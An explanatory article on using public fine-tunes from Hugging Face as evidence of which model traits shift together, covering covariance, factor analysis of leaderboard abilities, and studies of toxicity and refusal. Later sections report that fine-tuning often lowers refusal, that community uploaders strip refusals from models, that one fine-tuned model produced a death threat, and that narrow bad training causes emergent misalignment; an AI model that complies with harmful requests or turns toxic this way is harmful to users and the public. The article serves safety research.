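# Public Fine-Tunes on Model Hubs as Evidence of Which Model Traits Shift Together

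## What are public fine-tunes, and what does it mean for their traits to shift together?

A public fine-tune is a language model that someone made by training a downloadable model further and then uploaded for others to use. The largest collection is on the Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face. A researcher who knows which model a fine-tune started from can give both models the same test and see what the extra training changed. With hundreds of fine-tunes and more than one test, the researcher can also study which properties tend to change together.

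### The vocabulary of a model hub

A language model consists mainly of its weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text. Weights are open, roughly as the OECD defines the term, when the developer lets other people download them and run the model on their own machines. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people adopt such models, calls any weights available on Hugging Face "open-weight", whatever the licence and however little the developer has disclosed about them. This is a weaker standard than open source, since a company can release the weights but keep the training data private.

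A base model is the model from which all the others in a family descend. It usually comes from a large developer, as with Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of material, such as worked mathematics problems or customer-service conversations.

A low-rank adapter (often called a LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables. A table of 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns holds nearly 17 million numbers. An adapter might correct it by multiplying a 4,096-by-16 table by a 16-by-4,096 one and adding the result. The developer then trains about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent as many as in the original table.

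A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, usually without further training. A quantized copy is the same model at lower numerical precision (say 4 bits per weight instead of 16), so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Adapters count as fine-tunes because they are produced by training, which is generally not true of merges and quantized copies.

Each model on the Hub can have a model card, a page that describes it. Hugging Face's guide for uploaders, *Model Cards*, asks for the model's intended uses, limitations, training settings, datasets and test results. The card also has an optional field for the model or models that the uploader started from, and the site classifies the relationship as finetune, adapter, quantized or merge. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30 per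 cent of models named a parent.

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores on a fixed set of tests, or benchmarks. The most relevant one here is the Open LLM Leaderboard on Hugging Face. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) uses the leaderboard's scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks.

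The leaderboard's "Base model" column lists a variant's parent, the model its developer directly started from, which is usually itself a fine-tune. If one person fine-tunes Llama-3-8B into a chat model and another fine-tunes the chat model on medical text, the medical model has the chat model as its parent and Llama-3-8B as its base. Jin and colleagues had to work out the base models from other columns, and managed it for 3,360 of the 4,576.

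Model families can span several generations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the links among 1.86 million models and gives as an example an IBM Granite model with 146 descendants over five generations. The Granite model had eighteen direct children, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own.

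Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, records 3,265,679 models on the Hub on 23 November 2026, of which 441,895 had the tag for text generation. The others handle images, speech and much else, or have no such tag. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 models on 28 February. The two counts imply growth of about 2,200 models a day.

Far fewer than three million models are candidates for a comparison of behaviour. Wu and colleagues kept models that were at least six months old and at least 300 mebibytes in size, which left 967,002. They also required at least two "likes" from users, which removed about 93 per cent of those and left 66,909.

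Counts of derivatives need similar care. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen models, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Constellation Research reported that the company's figure had reached 151,448 by August, with 180 to 210 new derivatives each day. These totals include quantized copies as well as fine-tunes. In the Granite family, quantized copies outnumbered fine-tunes among the direct children by more than two to one.

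### Trait shifts and trait covariation

A trait is any measurable property of a model's behaviour. It may be an ability, such as solving mathematics problems, or a disposition, such as refusing dangerous requests, flattering the user or producing toxic text. (Laufer and colleagues use the word more loosely, for a model's licence, language and task labels. Their finding that models with the same parent resemble one another more than they resemble the parent is about those labels, and leaves open whether the models behave alike.)

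A trait shift is a variant's score on a trait minus its parent's score on the same test. As an invented example, suppose a parent model solves 40 per cent of the problems in a mathematics test and refuses 80 per cent of a set of harmful requests. Three people each fine-tune it differently, and a researcher runs the same two tests on the three variants.

| Model | Mathematics | Refusal | Mathematics shift | Refusal shift |
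|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 40 | 80 | | |
| Variant A | 50 | 71 | +10 | −9 |
| Variant B | 44 | 77 | +4 | −3 |
| Variant C | 38 | 80 | −2 | 0 |

Trait covariation is the tendency of two shifts to rise or fall together across many variants. The usual measures are the covariance and the correlation. For shifts Δa and Δb in n variants,

covariance = sum of (Δa − average Δa) × (Δb − average Δb), divided by n − 1.

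In the table, the average mathematics shift is +4 and the average refusal shift is −4. Variant A is 6 above the mathematics average and 5 below the refusal average, so it contributes 6 × −5 = −30 to the sum. Variant B contributes nothing because its mathematics shift is exactly average, and variant C contributes −6 × 4 = −24. The sum is −54 and the covariance is −27. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations (6 and about 4.6) gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and +1. Here it is −0.98, which means that variants with larger gains in mathematics tended to have larger losses in refusal. Three variants are far too few to support any conclusion.

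This calculation removes the average shifts. If all three variants had lost exactly 4 points of refusal, the average refusal shift would still be −4, but its covariance with the mathematics shift would be zero, whatever happened to their mathematics scores. The claims "fine-tuning lowers refusal" and "refusal falls most where mathematics rises most" can therefore each be true without the other.

Subtracting the parent's score matters when a researcher pools variants of different parents, as any study of the Hub has to. It doesn't change the correlation within the table, because all three variants have the same parent. Subtraction takes the same number off every score in a column, so the raw scores also correlate at −0.98. But a second, stronger parent might score 70 in mathematics and 95 in refusal, and have three variants with the same shifts as A, B and C. Their raw scores in mathematics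 and refusal would be 80 and 86, 74 and 92, and 68 and 95. Across all six variants, the shifts would still correlate at −0.98, but the raw scores would correlate at +0.71.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The positive one arises because the stronger parent was better at mathematics and also refused more, and its variants inherited both advantages. It would help someone guess an unfamiliar model's refusal rate from its mathematics score. It would mislead a developer who wanted to know how training a model on mathematics would affect its refusals, because in both families the variants that improved at mathematics refused less. Jin and colleagues make the general point by treating the base model as a confounder, a common cause of all of a variant's scores that can make two abilities look connected even when fine-tuning never moved them together.

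The subtraction depends on an accurate record of each model's parent. Ritch developed a way to measure from weights alone how closely two models are related, and used it to check parents that uploaders had listed on the Hub. Of the 101 listings checked, two named a parent that seemed unrelated to the model.

A set of eight training runs had a subtler problem. The uploader had listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent, but their weights were about a hundred times closer to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version Alibaba released without the later training that makes a model follow instructions. Ritch does not conclude that the listing is wrong. If it is wrong, subtracting the listed parent's scores will mix the effect of each run with the difference between Alibaba's two versions, which will add the same error to all eight shifts.

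### Observation and experiment

Covariation matters in practice because developers may test only the trait they meant to change. For example, someone who trains a model to be better at mathematics may test only its mathematics. If the same training also makes the model more likely to comply with dangerous requests or to flatter users, the developer may well release it without knowing.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model, produced toxic text after fine-tuning on Dolly, a general-purpose collection of instructions and answers. The text included a death threat about voting, and the original model had not produced anything of that kind. The fine-tuned model still refused most of the harmful requests in the test, so a developer who looked only at the refusal rate could have missed the change.

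Spillover is a change in one trait that comes from training aimed at another. It can be helpful, as when Jin and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions may also make it better at mathematics, since a correct solution often depends on following a format and working through steps in order.

Two traits can also shift together without spillover because of bundled training data, meaning materials that developers tend to use together. Suppose most people who fine-tune for mathematics also mix in a popular set of chat transcripts in which the assistant never refuses. Their models will get better at mathematics and refuse less often, even though the mathematics problems had no effect on refusal. A developer can fix this by dropping the transcripts and keeping the mathematics problems, but that wouldn't fix spillover, where the mathematics problems themselves reduce refusal.

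An experiment can separate the two. The researcher trains one copy of a parent on the mathematics problems alone, another on the transcripts alone and a third on both, keeps everything else the same, and compares the shifts. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) is a similar controlled study, but it measures how several parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, the group that includes adapters, affect safety. Like a study of trait shifts, it reports every result as a change from the starting model.

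Overall, the changes had no consistent direction. Models built on Gemma became less safe in all eleven hazard categories, while those built on Llama best preserved their safety. Testing only one of the two would have led to quite a different conclusion. This makes it expensive to rely on experiments alone, because each new base model, method or dataset multiplies the number of training runs.

People have already fine-tuned many models and shared them on the Hub, so a researcher who uses them pays only for the testing. Jin and colleagues turned to leaderboard data partly because controlled retraining on such a scale would be prohibitively expensive. Even small models have many public variants. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counts about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four base models with between one and two billion weights each.

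Public fine-tunes also reflect how people modify models in practice. The study usually picked three or four of those 2,700 per base model. Even these covered ordinary fine-tuning, adapters, reinforcement learning and direct edits to the weights, for purposes from writing code to deliberately removing refusals. Few laboratories would design experiments this varied, or this close to the models people download.

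Horwitz and colleagues defend the study of whole model populations by comparing it to Darwin's move from cataloguing specimens to explaining how populations evolve, and to medicine's move from anecdotes about patients to large clinical trials. The comparison with Darwin is fair, but the one with clinical trials overstates what the Hub can show. In a randomised trial, a difference between the groups can count as an effect of the treatment because the investigators assign it at random, whereas nobody randomly assigns fine-tuning to the models on the Hub.

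Developers on the Hub choose their own parent model, dataset and training method, and may do so with several traits in mind. Someone who wants a mathematics model that doesn't refuse requests will choose a parent and a dataset that suit both aims, and the two traits will shift together because the developer wanted both. Correlation across thousands of such variants is good evidence of which traits tend to change together in practice, but much weaker evidence of what a given kind of training would do to a given model. Shared ancestry, merges and quantized copies, undisclosed training data, selective publication and the pursuit of leaderboard scores can also distort the correlation itself.

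## Which abilities rise and fall together across public fine-tunes?

Across the thousands of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, nearly all measured abilities rise and fall together. A model that does better than average at school mathematics usually does better at history, law and common sense too. Part of this pattern comes from differences between base models rather than from fine-tuning. The clearest finding among variants of a single base is that instruction following and mathematics tend to rise together, at least in the Llama and Qwen families, which researchers have studied most closely.

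### A general factor

Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They study the pattern with factor analysis, which tries to explain many correlated scores by a few unobserved quantities, or factors. Its basic equation is

scores = loadings × factors + error, or x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one model's test scores, and f is a shorter list of its factor values. L is a table of loadings with a row for each test and a column for each factor. A high loading means the test score depends heavily on that factor. The error e covers anything specific to one test, such as an oddly worded prompt.

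Suppose there is only one factor, with loadings of 0.9 for a reading test and 0.6 for an arithmetic test. If the scores are standardized and the errors are unrelated, the factor accounts for 0.9² = 81 per cent of the variance in reading and 0.6² = 36 per cent in arithmetic, and the two tests should correlate at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. In practice, the researcher knows only the correlations and estimates the loadings from them. If one column of loadings reproduces all the correlations, one factor is enough.

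In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to 29 language models and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Twenty-nine models is a small sample for this method, and the leaderboard provided a much larger one.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, downloaded the scores of 3,862 leaderboard models in March 2024. Many were slight variations on one another, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to remove near-duplicates, which left 2,680. Within three months, another 264 had disappeared from the site. The researchers then treated two models as too similar if they had the same number of parameters and their names differed by 20 or fewer single-character edits, which cut the sample to 591.

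The name rule is crude because twenty edits can turn many short names into completely different ones. It probably also discarded models that had little in common except their size. But the results barely changed when Ilić and Gignac repeated the analysis on samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, so the exact cut doesn't seem to matter much.

All 66 pairs of the twelve tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical batteries of human tests. A statistical model with the four expected abilities below the general one (reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialised knowledge) gave impossible results, including negative variances. A model with a single factor didn't fit well either.

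The version they accepted has a general factor, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and three pairs of tests that share some extra correlation. They added one of those pairs only after the software's diagnostics suggested it. The general factor accounts for 65.6 per cent of the variance in the scores, which supports a strong general tendency but not the idea that the leaderboard measures only one ability.

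The choice of tests also helps explain the high figure. Nine of the twelve came from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Three of those nine, meant to measure knowledge of ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous facts, correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so for this population they were practically the same test. Ilić and Gignac accept that a narrow set of tests may have inflated the general factor, though they note that even the verbal parts of human intelligence tests correlate less strongly than this.

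The leaderboard later switched to a second version with six harder tests. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, reanalysed both versions, mainly to see whether a factor score would rank models better than a simple average. On the second version, a one-factor model fitted well by one standard measure (a CFI of 0.965, where higher is better) but badly by another (an RMSEA of 0.134, where anything above about 0.10 is usually too high). The fit became acceptable after Federiakin allowed five of the fifteen pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the single factor explained. The model fitted the first version somewhat worse.

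### How much of the general factor is size?

Unlike human test-takers, some language models are hundreds of times larger than others, and larger models do better at almost everything. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with parameter count, with the steepest gains up to about ten billion parameters.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that a dominant factor in such data largely reflects model size. Ordinary factor analysis does not account for size, so if size affects every test, its effect will appear as an ability. Kearns makes the same criticism of observational scaling laws, an earlier use of public models in which researchers predicted scores on difficult tasks from a few components of the scores on easier ones.

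To test the argument, Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 leaderboard models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning puzzles. The parts include detecting sarcasm and identifying the shape that a piece of drawing code would produce. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tests shared. Differences in model size accounted for a little under half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.474).

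Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes two changes. It lets each factor depend on the logarithm of the model's parameter count, and it rescales the scores. The rescaling is there because accuracy has a floor (the score from guessing) and a ceiling of 100 per cent. The same improvement in ability may add twenty points in the middle of the range and only two near either end. If c is the guessing rate and b is the observed score, the rescaled score depends on

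log[(b − c) / (1 − b)],

which stretches out the two ends.

With both the rescaling and the term for size, no single factor dominated, and the three largest had 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. The rescaling caused most of this change. When Kearns fitted a version with the rescaling but no term for size, the shares were almost the same, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The change is therefore not good evidence that size had produced the dominant factor. Adding size improved the fit by the two criteria that weigh accuracy against complexity, but it hardly changed the factors.

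A simpler calculation in the same thesis shows more clearly how much model size matters. The average correlation between the 19 parts was 0.64 before any adjustment. It fell to 0.48 when Kearns fitted a curve for the effect of size on each part and correlated what was left over. Size therefore explains some of the general pattern, but most of the correlation remains.

Even 0.48 may overstate how much abilities move together under fine-tuning, because adjusting for size doesn't account for differences in the base models' training data. Two base models with seven billion parameters may have been trained on text that differs greatly in amount and quality.

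Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines why a general factor exists, though in leading models from large companies rather than in fine-tunes. One general component accounted for about half the variance in these models' benchmark scores. A single underlying ability could govern performance on many tasks, or the abilities could be unrelated but improve together because customers want all of them and companies work on them at the same time.

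Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, so a correlation can't rule out the second possibility, which is bundled training data on the scale of a whole company. Epoch AI found a weak hint that supports it. A second, smaller component mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Those models were strong at carrying out tasks on a computer and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits with what Anthropic chose to work on.

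### Variants of one base model

Comparing variants of the same base model almost completely removes differences in size, because fine-tuning normally doesn't change the number of parameters. Every variant of Llama-3-8B, for example, has about eight billion. The variants also share an architecture and Meta's original training, so whatever makes one better than another must have happened afterwards.

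Jin and colleagues built their study on this idea. They sorted leaderboard models into families, mostly by finding the base model's name in the variant's name, and otherwise by architecture and parameter count. Because many developers use the Llama architecture without Meta's weights, a model sorted by the second method needed between 7.8 and 8.3 billion parameters to count as Llama-3-8B. They then asked whether scores on the six tests in the leaderboard's second version vary in the same way in every family.

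The tests were IFEval (following instructions about things like format and length), BBH, the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MuSR (multi-step reasoning), and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

Jin and colleagues began with principal component analysis, which is similar to factor analysis but has no error term. Three components captured about 97 per cent of the variance in the six tests. When they repeated the analysis within each of the eight most common families, five gave nearly the same three components (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B), while Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B gave clearly different ones. Whether two abilities move together therefore depends partly on the base model.

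This matters for anyone who wants to fill in missing scores. The researchers hid half of the results on three of the six tests for Qwen2.5-14B variants, then predicted them first from the whole leaderboard and then from the 332 models in that family alone. Using only the family gave a lower average error for nineteen of the twenty possible choices of three tests, often by a wide margin. In one case the error fell from 12.4 points to 7.0.

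Some of the variation within a family comes from fine-tuning that went wrong. When Jin and colleagues dropped every variant whose average score was below its base model's, the spread of scores on BBH and MMLU-Pro shrank considerably. Much of the apparent variation in general reasoning was therefore the difference between intact and damaged models. Careless training can harm many abilities at once, so abilities that fall together do not necessarily rise together under competent training.

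After adjusting for the computing power used in the original training, Jin and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning raised scores by an average of 13.9 points on IFEval and 3.7 on MATH, and lowered them by 4.4 on MMLU-Pro and 2.2 on GPQA, with smaller effects on BBH and MuSR. These averages are not evidence that the abilities rise and fall together. Jin and colleagues also warn that the estimates are true effects only if people fine-tune different bases for similar purposes, which they think would be hard to establish.

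### From general reasoning to mathematics

Jin and colleagues wanted to know which abilities influence which. A correlation alone can't show this because it is the same in both directions, so they used a method that makes stronger assumptions.

They suppose that each model has three underlying factors, z₁, z₂ and z₃, arranged in order. Independent influences, which they call sources and write as ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃, act on one factor each. A source might represent the amount of training aimed at a particular skill. Earlier factors can affect later ones, but not the reverse:

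z₁ = (a weight) × ε₁

z₂ = (a weight) × z₁ + (a weight) × ε₂

z₃ = (a weight) × z₁ + (a weight) × z₂ + (a weight) × ε₃.

The six test scores are then fixed combinations of the three factors. The weights in these equations can differ between base models, but the factors must combine into test scores in the same way for every base model.

The method recovers the factors by running this process in reverse. If x is the list of six scores for a variant of base k, then

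ε = B_k H x.

H is a 3×6 table that converts test scores into factors and is the same for all bases. B_k is a 3×3 table that converts factors into sources for one base. Its entries above the diagonal are zero because later factors have no effect on earlier ones.

The first step is to run independent component analysis separately for each base. This technique looks for combinations of mixed signals that vary independently, like separating two voices recorded by two microphones. It works only when the sources aren't normally distributed. For each base, it produces a table M_k, which should equal B_k H except that its rows may be in the wrong order.

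The second step uses the zeros in B_k to find H. If the rows are in the right order, the first row of every M_k must be a multiple of the first row of H, so these rows should point in the same direction across bases. The second rows can contain different amounts of the first row of H. Once that part is removed, the remainders should also point in the same direction across bases, and likewise for the third rows.

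Since nobody knows the right order, the third step is to try them all. Three rows have six possible orders, so four bases have 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. For each combination, the algorithm estimates H, finds the lower-triangular tables that fit best, and calculates how far the resulting sources are from independent. It keeps the combination with the smallest error, where zero is a perfect fit.

Jin and colleagues ran this on different subsets of the five similar families. The fit was best without Qwen2-7B, with an error of 0.04, and the main result comes from the remaining four families, which have more than 1,500 variants between them. The sample is large, but they chose these four families partly because the model fits them well.

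Even with perfect data, the method can't distinguish a factor from a mixture of it and the factors before it. Jin and colleagues used this freedom to align each factor with the test that matched it best. They interpret the first factor, which matched BBH, as general capability; the second, which matched IFEval, as instruction following; and the third, which matched MATH, as advanced mathematics. The table below shows the weights between them, with the last column taken from a later run on six base models.

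| Base model | General → instruction | General → mathematics | Instruction → mathematics | Instruction → mathematics (six bases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.76 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | | | | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | | | | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | −0.20 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.70 | −0.22 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

For Llama-3-8B, an increase of one standard deviation in the second source raises the second factor by 24 and therefore mathematics by about 6.5 points (0.27 × 24). Traced back through H, this corresponds to a gain of about 20 points on IFEval if the other four scores stay the same. The link is about twice as strong in the Qwen families.

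The label "instruction following" only partly describes the second factor, which weights IFEval at 0.93 but also weights MATH at 0.77. The third factor is almost exactly the MATH score. The arrow from the second factor to the third therefore runs from a blend of instruction following and mathematics to mathematics, so neither 0.27 nor 0.59 measures the effect of instruction following alone.

The same weights suggest that mathematics and instruction following can also move in opposite directions. A change that affects only the third factor must leave the second unchanged, so if mathematics rises by one point and the other four tests don't move, IFEval has to fall by about 0.8 points. This would fit a pattern in which variants that specialise in mathematics become worse at following instructions, while broader instruction tuning improves both.

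### How well the result holds up

The assumption of linearity is doubtful for the same reason that Kearns rescaled the scores. On the hardest MATH problems, Llama-3-8B gets about 5 per cent right and Qwen2.5-14B about 29 per cent. A model that solves very few problems can improve quite a lot without solving many more. The weaker link in the Llama families may therefore mean only that the test is too hard for them. Three linear factors also reproduce four of the six tests almost perfectly, but fit GPQA and especially MuSR less well.

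The same conversion from scores to factors does not work for every base. Jin and colleagues applied the line relating BBH to the first factor in the four main families to seven others. It worked very well for Llama-2-7B (R² = 0.97) and reasonably for Gemma-2-9B (0.76). For Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, R² was slightly below zero, so guessing the average would have been at least as accurate. They therefore limit their causal conclusions to the four main bases.

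Adding two more base models from the same developers, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, changed part of the result. The first factor had represented general reasoning, but it became a kind of trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised abilities.

Jin and colleagues traced the change to the independent component analysis, which had found two plausible candidates for the first factor. One combined BBH and MMLU-Pro. The other gave those two tests positive weights and IFEval and MATH negative ones. The errors were similar whichever the algorithm picked, and the researchers say it is hard to argue that either makes more sense. The two new families were also small, with 65 and 94 models, so chance could have had a larger effect on the results.

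The link from the second factor to mathematics remained. It was positive in all six families and again stronger for Qwen, though the estimates for the two original Llama bases fell by more than half. Its consistency across families makes it the most credible part of the hierarchy. The claim that general reasoning comes first is much less secure.

But the link was less stable when the researchers removed the variants that scored below their base on average. They describe the overall pattern as unchanged, though with a worse fit (the error rose from 0.04 to 0.13). In their graphs, however, the weight from the second factor to the third has one sign for both Llama bases and the opposite sign for both Qwen bases.

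The filter may be partly responsible for the change of sign. A variant that does badly at instruction following stays in the sample only if its other scores make up for it, which lowers the correlation between tests. Even so, a correlation that changes sign when the weakest models are removed does not reliably predict how instruction tuning will affect mathematics in a well-made variant.

The order of the factors also depends on what the leaderboard tests. On its first version, which had no test like IFEval, the same method applied to five base models found a chain from truthfulness to general reasoning to mathematics. On separate MMLU scores for three levels of mathematics, the first factor was close to college mathematics, with elementary and high-school mathematics after it. Jin and colleagues call this counterintuitive. If "earlier" meant "more basic", college mathematics should have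 come last, so it seems safer to read these chains as summaries of how scores vary than as the order in which models acquire skills.

Bundled training data is a more basic problem, because the method assumes that each source acts directly on only one factor. If most people who teach Qwen models to follow instructions use datasets that also contain worked mathematics, independent component analysis will treat their training as a single source. In the results, the gain in mathematics will seem to have passed through instruction following, even if the mathematics problems did all the work. The stronger link in the Qwen families could have the same explanation, if developers who want a mathematics model tend to start from Qwen. (A small follow-up training test by Jin and colleagues raised mathematics in two Qwen bases but not in Llama-3-8B.)

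Inheritance could also produce the link. On the leaderboard, instruction-tuned variants of Qwen2.5-14B average 82 per cent on IFEval and 55 per cent on MATH, compared with 36 and 29 per cent for the base model. A model fine-tuned from one of these variants starts with both gains. Jin and colleagues group models by base and don't subtract the scores of each variant's parent, so a single training run that improved both abilities can show up again in every model descended from it.

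## Do refusal, toxicity and other dispositions shift together?

Fine-tuning often changes how readily a model refuses requests or produces toxic text, but there is little evidence on whether such dispositions change together. The main studies of dispositions cover about a dozen public fine-tunes or fewer, and most measure only one disposition. The studies of abilities, by contrast, could draw on thousands of leaderboard models, each with scores on at least six tests.

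Controlled experiments give some reason to expect dispositions to shift together, notably those on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. Among public fine-tunes, the clearest sign of this is that variants that lose more general ability also tend to comply more with harmful requests, but that finding is based on only eleven variants.

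### Toxicity in 28 models

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested 28 small models from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families in an early study, *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*. Four were base models, six were instruction-tuned versions from the same developers, and six were versions the researchers fine-tuned themselves. The other twelve were community variants, two for each instruction-tuned model.

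The researchers found the community variants by sorting Hugging Face search results by monthly downloads and leaving out quantized copies. Together, the twelve variants had about 64,000 downloads in a month. A Chinese-language variant of Llama-3.1-8B accounted for about 41,000 of these, while one Phi-3 variant had only 16, so not all of them were popular.

Each model responded to 2,400 prompts with at most 50 tokens (words or parts of words). A thousand prompts were a random sample from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, and another thousand came from its most toxic part. The remaining 400 concerned race, gender, age and religion. A hate speech classifier scored every output from 0 to 1, and outputs above 0.5 counted as toxic. The table gives each model's percentage of toxic outputs, and a variant's purpose where its name makes that clear.

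| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly | First community variant | Second community variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.0 (refusals removed) | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 4.0 (German) | 5.5 (Chinese) |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 | 2.4 (customer support) | 6.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.8 (refusals removed) | 0.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | | 3.5 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 3.9 |
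| Phi-3.5-mini | | 3.9 | 6.4 | 4.8 (Italian) | 3.6 (Japanese) |

The developers' own instruction tuning reduced toxicity in all four families where a base model was available. Toxicity rose in eight community variants and fell in four, but no fall was larger than 0.3 points.

Removing refusals is a common aim on the Hub, where *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models of this kind. If refusal and toxicity were closely linked, these models should be more toxic than their parents. The Llama-2-7B variant produced toxic outputs 10.0 per cent of the time, compared with 6.3 per cent for its parent. The Gemma-2-2B variant produced 18 toxic outputs out of 2,400, only three more than its parent. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the two uploaders may have used different data, but the documentation wasn't detailed enough to tell.

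The kind of prompt may also matter, since a model without refusals will comply with requests that its parent would have turned down but won't necessarily become abusive when given half a sentence to finish. The study also didn't measure refusal, so the only evidence that these two models refuse less is that their uploaders wanted them to. A Phi-3-mini variant whose name doesn't suggest that aim was just as toxic as the Llama-2-7B one.

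A model's overall toxicity rate can stay almost the same while its results on different kinds of prompts move in opposite directions. The second Llama-2-7B variant has an overall rate of 6.0 per cent, against its parent's 6.3. Its rate on the most toxic prompts rose from 7.8 to 10.5 per cent, but its toxic outputs on the 400 prompts about race, gender, age and religion fell from 44 to 13. Across all twelve variants, the shifts on random and on highly toxic prompts correlate at 0.84, so at least these two measures seem to capture much the same trait.

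### The same training, different shifts

The researchers trained low-rank adapters for the six models in the "After Dolly" column on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. Toxicity still rose by at least 2.5 points in every family except Llama-2-7B, where the small drop could be due to chance. It rose most in Gemma-2B, from 1.1 to 8.8 per cent.

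Hawkins and colleagues offer two possible explanations and leave testing them to later experiments. Fine-tuning might make a model forget its safety training, in which case its toxicity should move back towards that of its base model. Or the model might learn patterns from the new data, in which case all models trained on Dolly should end up with similar toxicity rates.

Their figures fit the second explanation somewhat better. The six models ranged from 0.6 to 6.3 per cent before training and from 5.8 to 8.8 per cent afterwards. Gemma-2B ended up well above its base model's 5.0 per cent, which forgetting alone would not explain. Llama-2-7B moved slightly away from its base model's 9.2 per cent. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from six models and a single dataset.

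The same training added 7.7 points to one model and took half a point off another, largely because they started in different places. Such differences can mislead studies of whether traits shift together. Suppose a parent with very low toxicity also refuses nearly every harmful request. Its variants have plenty of room to become more toxic and refuse less, while those of a parent that is already toxic and compliant have little room to do either. If a researcher pools both sets of variants, the two shifts will correlate even if they are unrelated within each family. Subtracting the parent's score does not remove this effect.

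A single training run can also mislead. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes a similar experiment in which researchers mainly fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly or Alpaca, another general instruction dataset. The safety results varied surprisingly even with seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up, so differences of a point or two between individual models in the table above mean little.

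It seems more certain that fine-tuning generally reduces refusals. *SafeTune* (2026) compares 16 fine-tuned versions of newer Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with their instruction-tuned parents. The fine-tuning data covered mathematics, code, medicine and law, and also included the Dolly dataset. Fifteen of the 16 models refused fewer harmful requests than their parents.

### What fourteen models can show

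Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, compared refusal with a signal in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. Messenger measured how far apart the activations were for 16 harmful prompts and 16 similar harmless ones, such as questions about building a bomb and building a birdhouse. A large gap means the model represents the two kinds of request very differently.

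The sample had fourteen models: seven instruction-tuned models, two base models and five community variants whose makers had removed or weakened refusals. Messenger also gave each model 20 harmful requests and recorded how often it complied. Models with a larger gap tended to comply less often (correlation −0.546, p = 0.043). A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was weaker at −0.423 and not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

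A confidence interval shows how little fourteen models can settle. The usual method first converts the correlation r to

z = ½ log[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

because z has a nearly normal distribution with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). Here z is −0.613 and the standard error is 1/√11, or 0.302. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from −1.204 to −0.022. Converting back to correlations gives a 95 per cent interval from −0.83 to −0.02.

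This interval excludes a positive correlation and an almost perfect negative one, but the signal could still account for anywhere from practically none to about two-thirds of the variation in compliance. The same calculation for the rank correlation gives roughly −0.8 to +0.15, which includes zero. Estimating a correlation of this size to within about 0.1 either way would require around 190 models.

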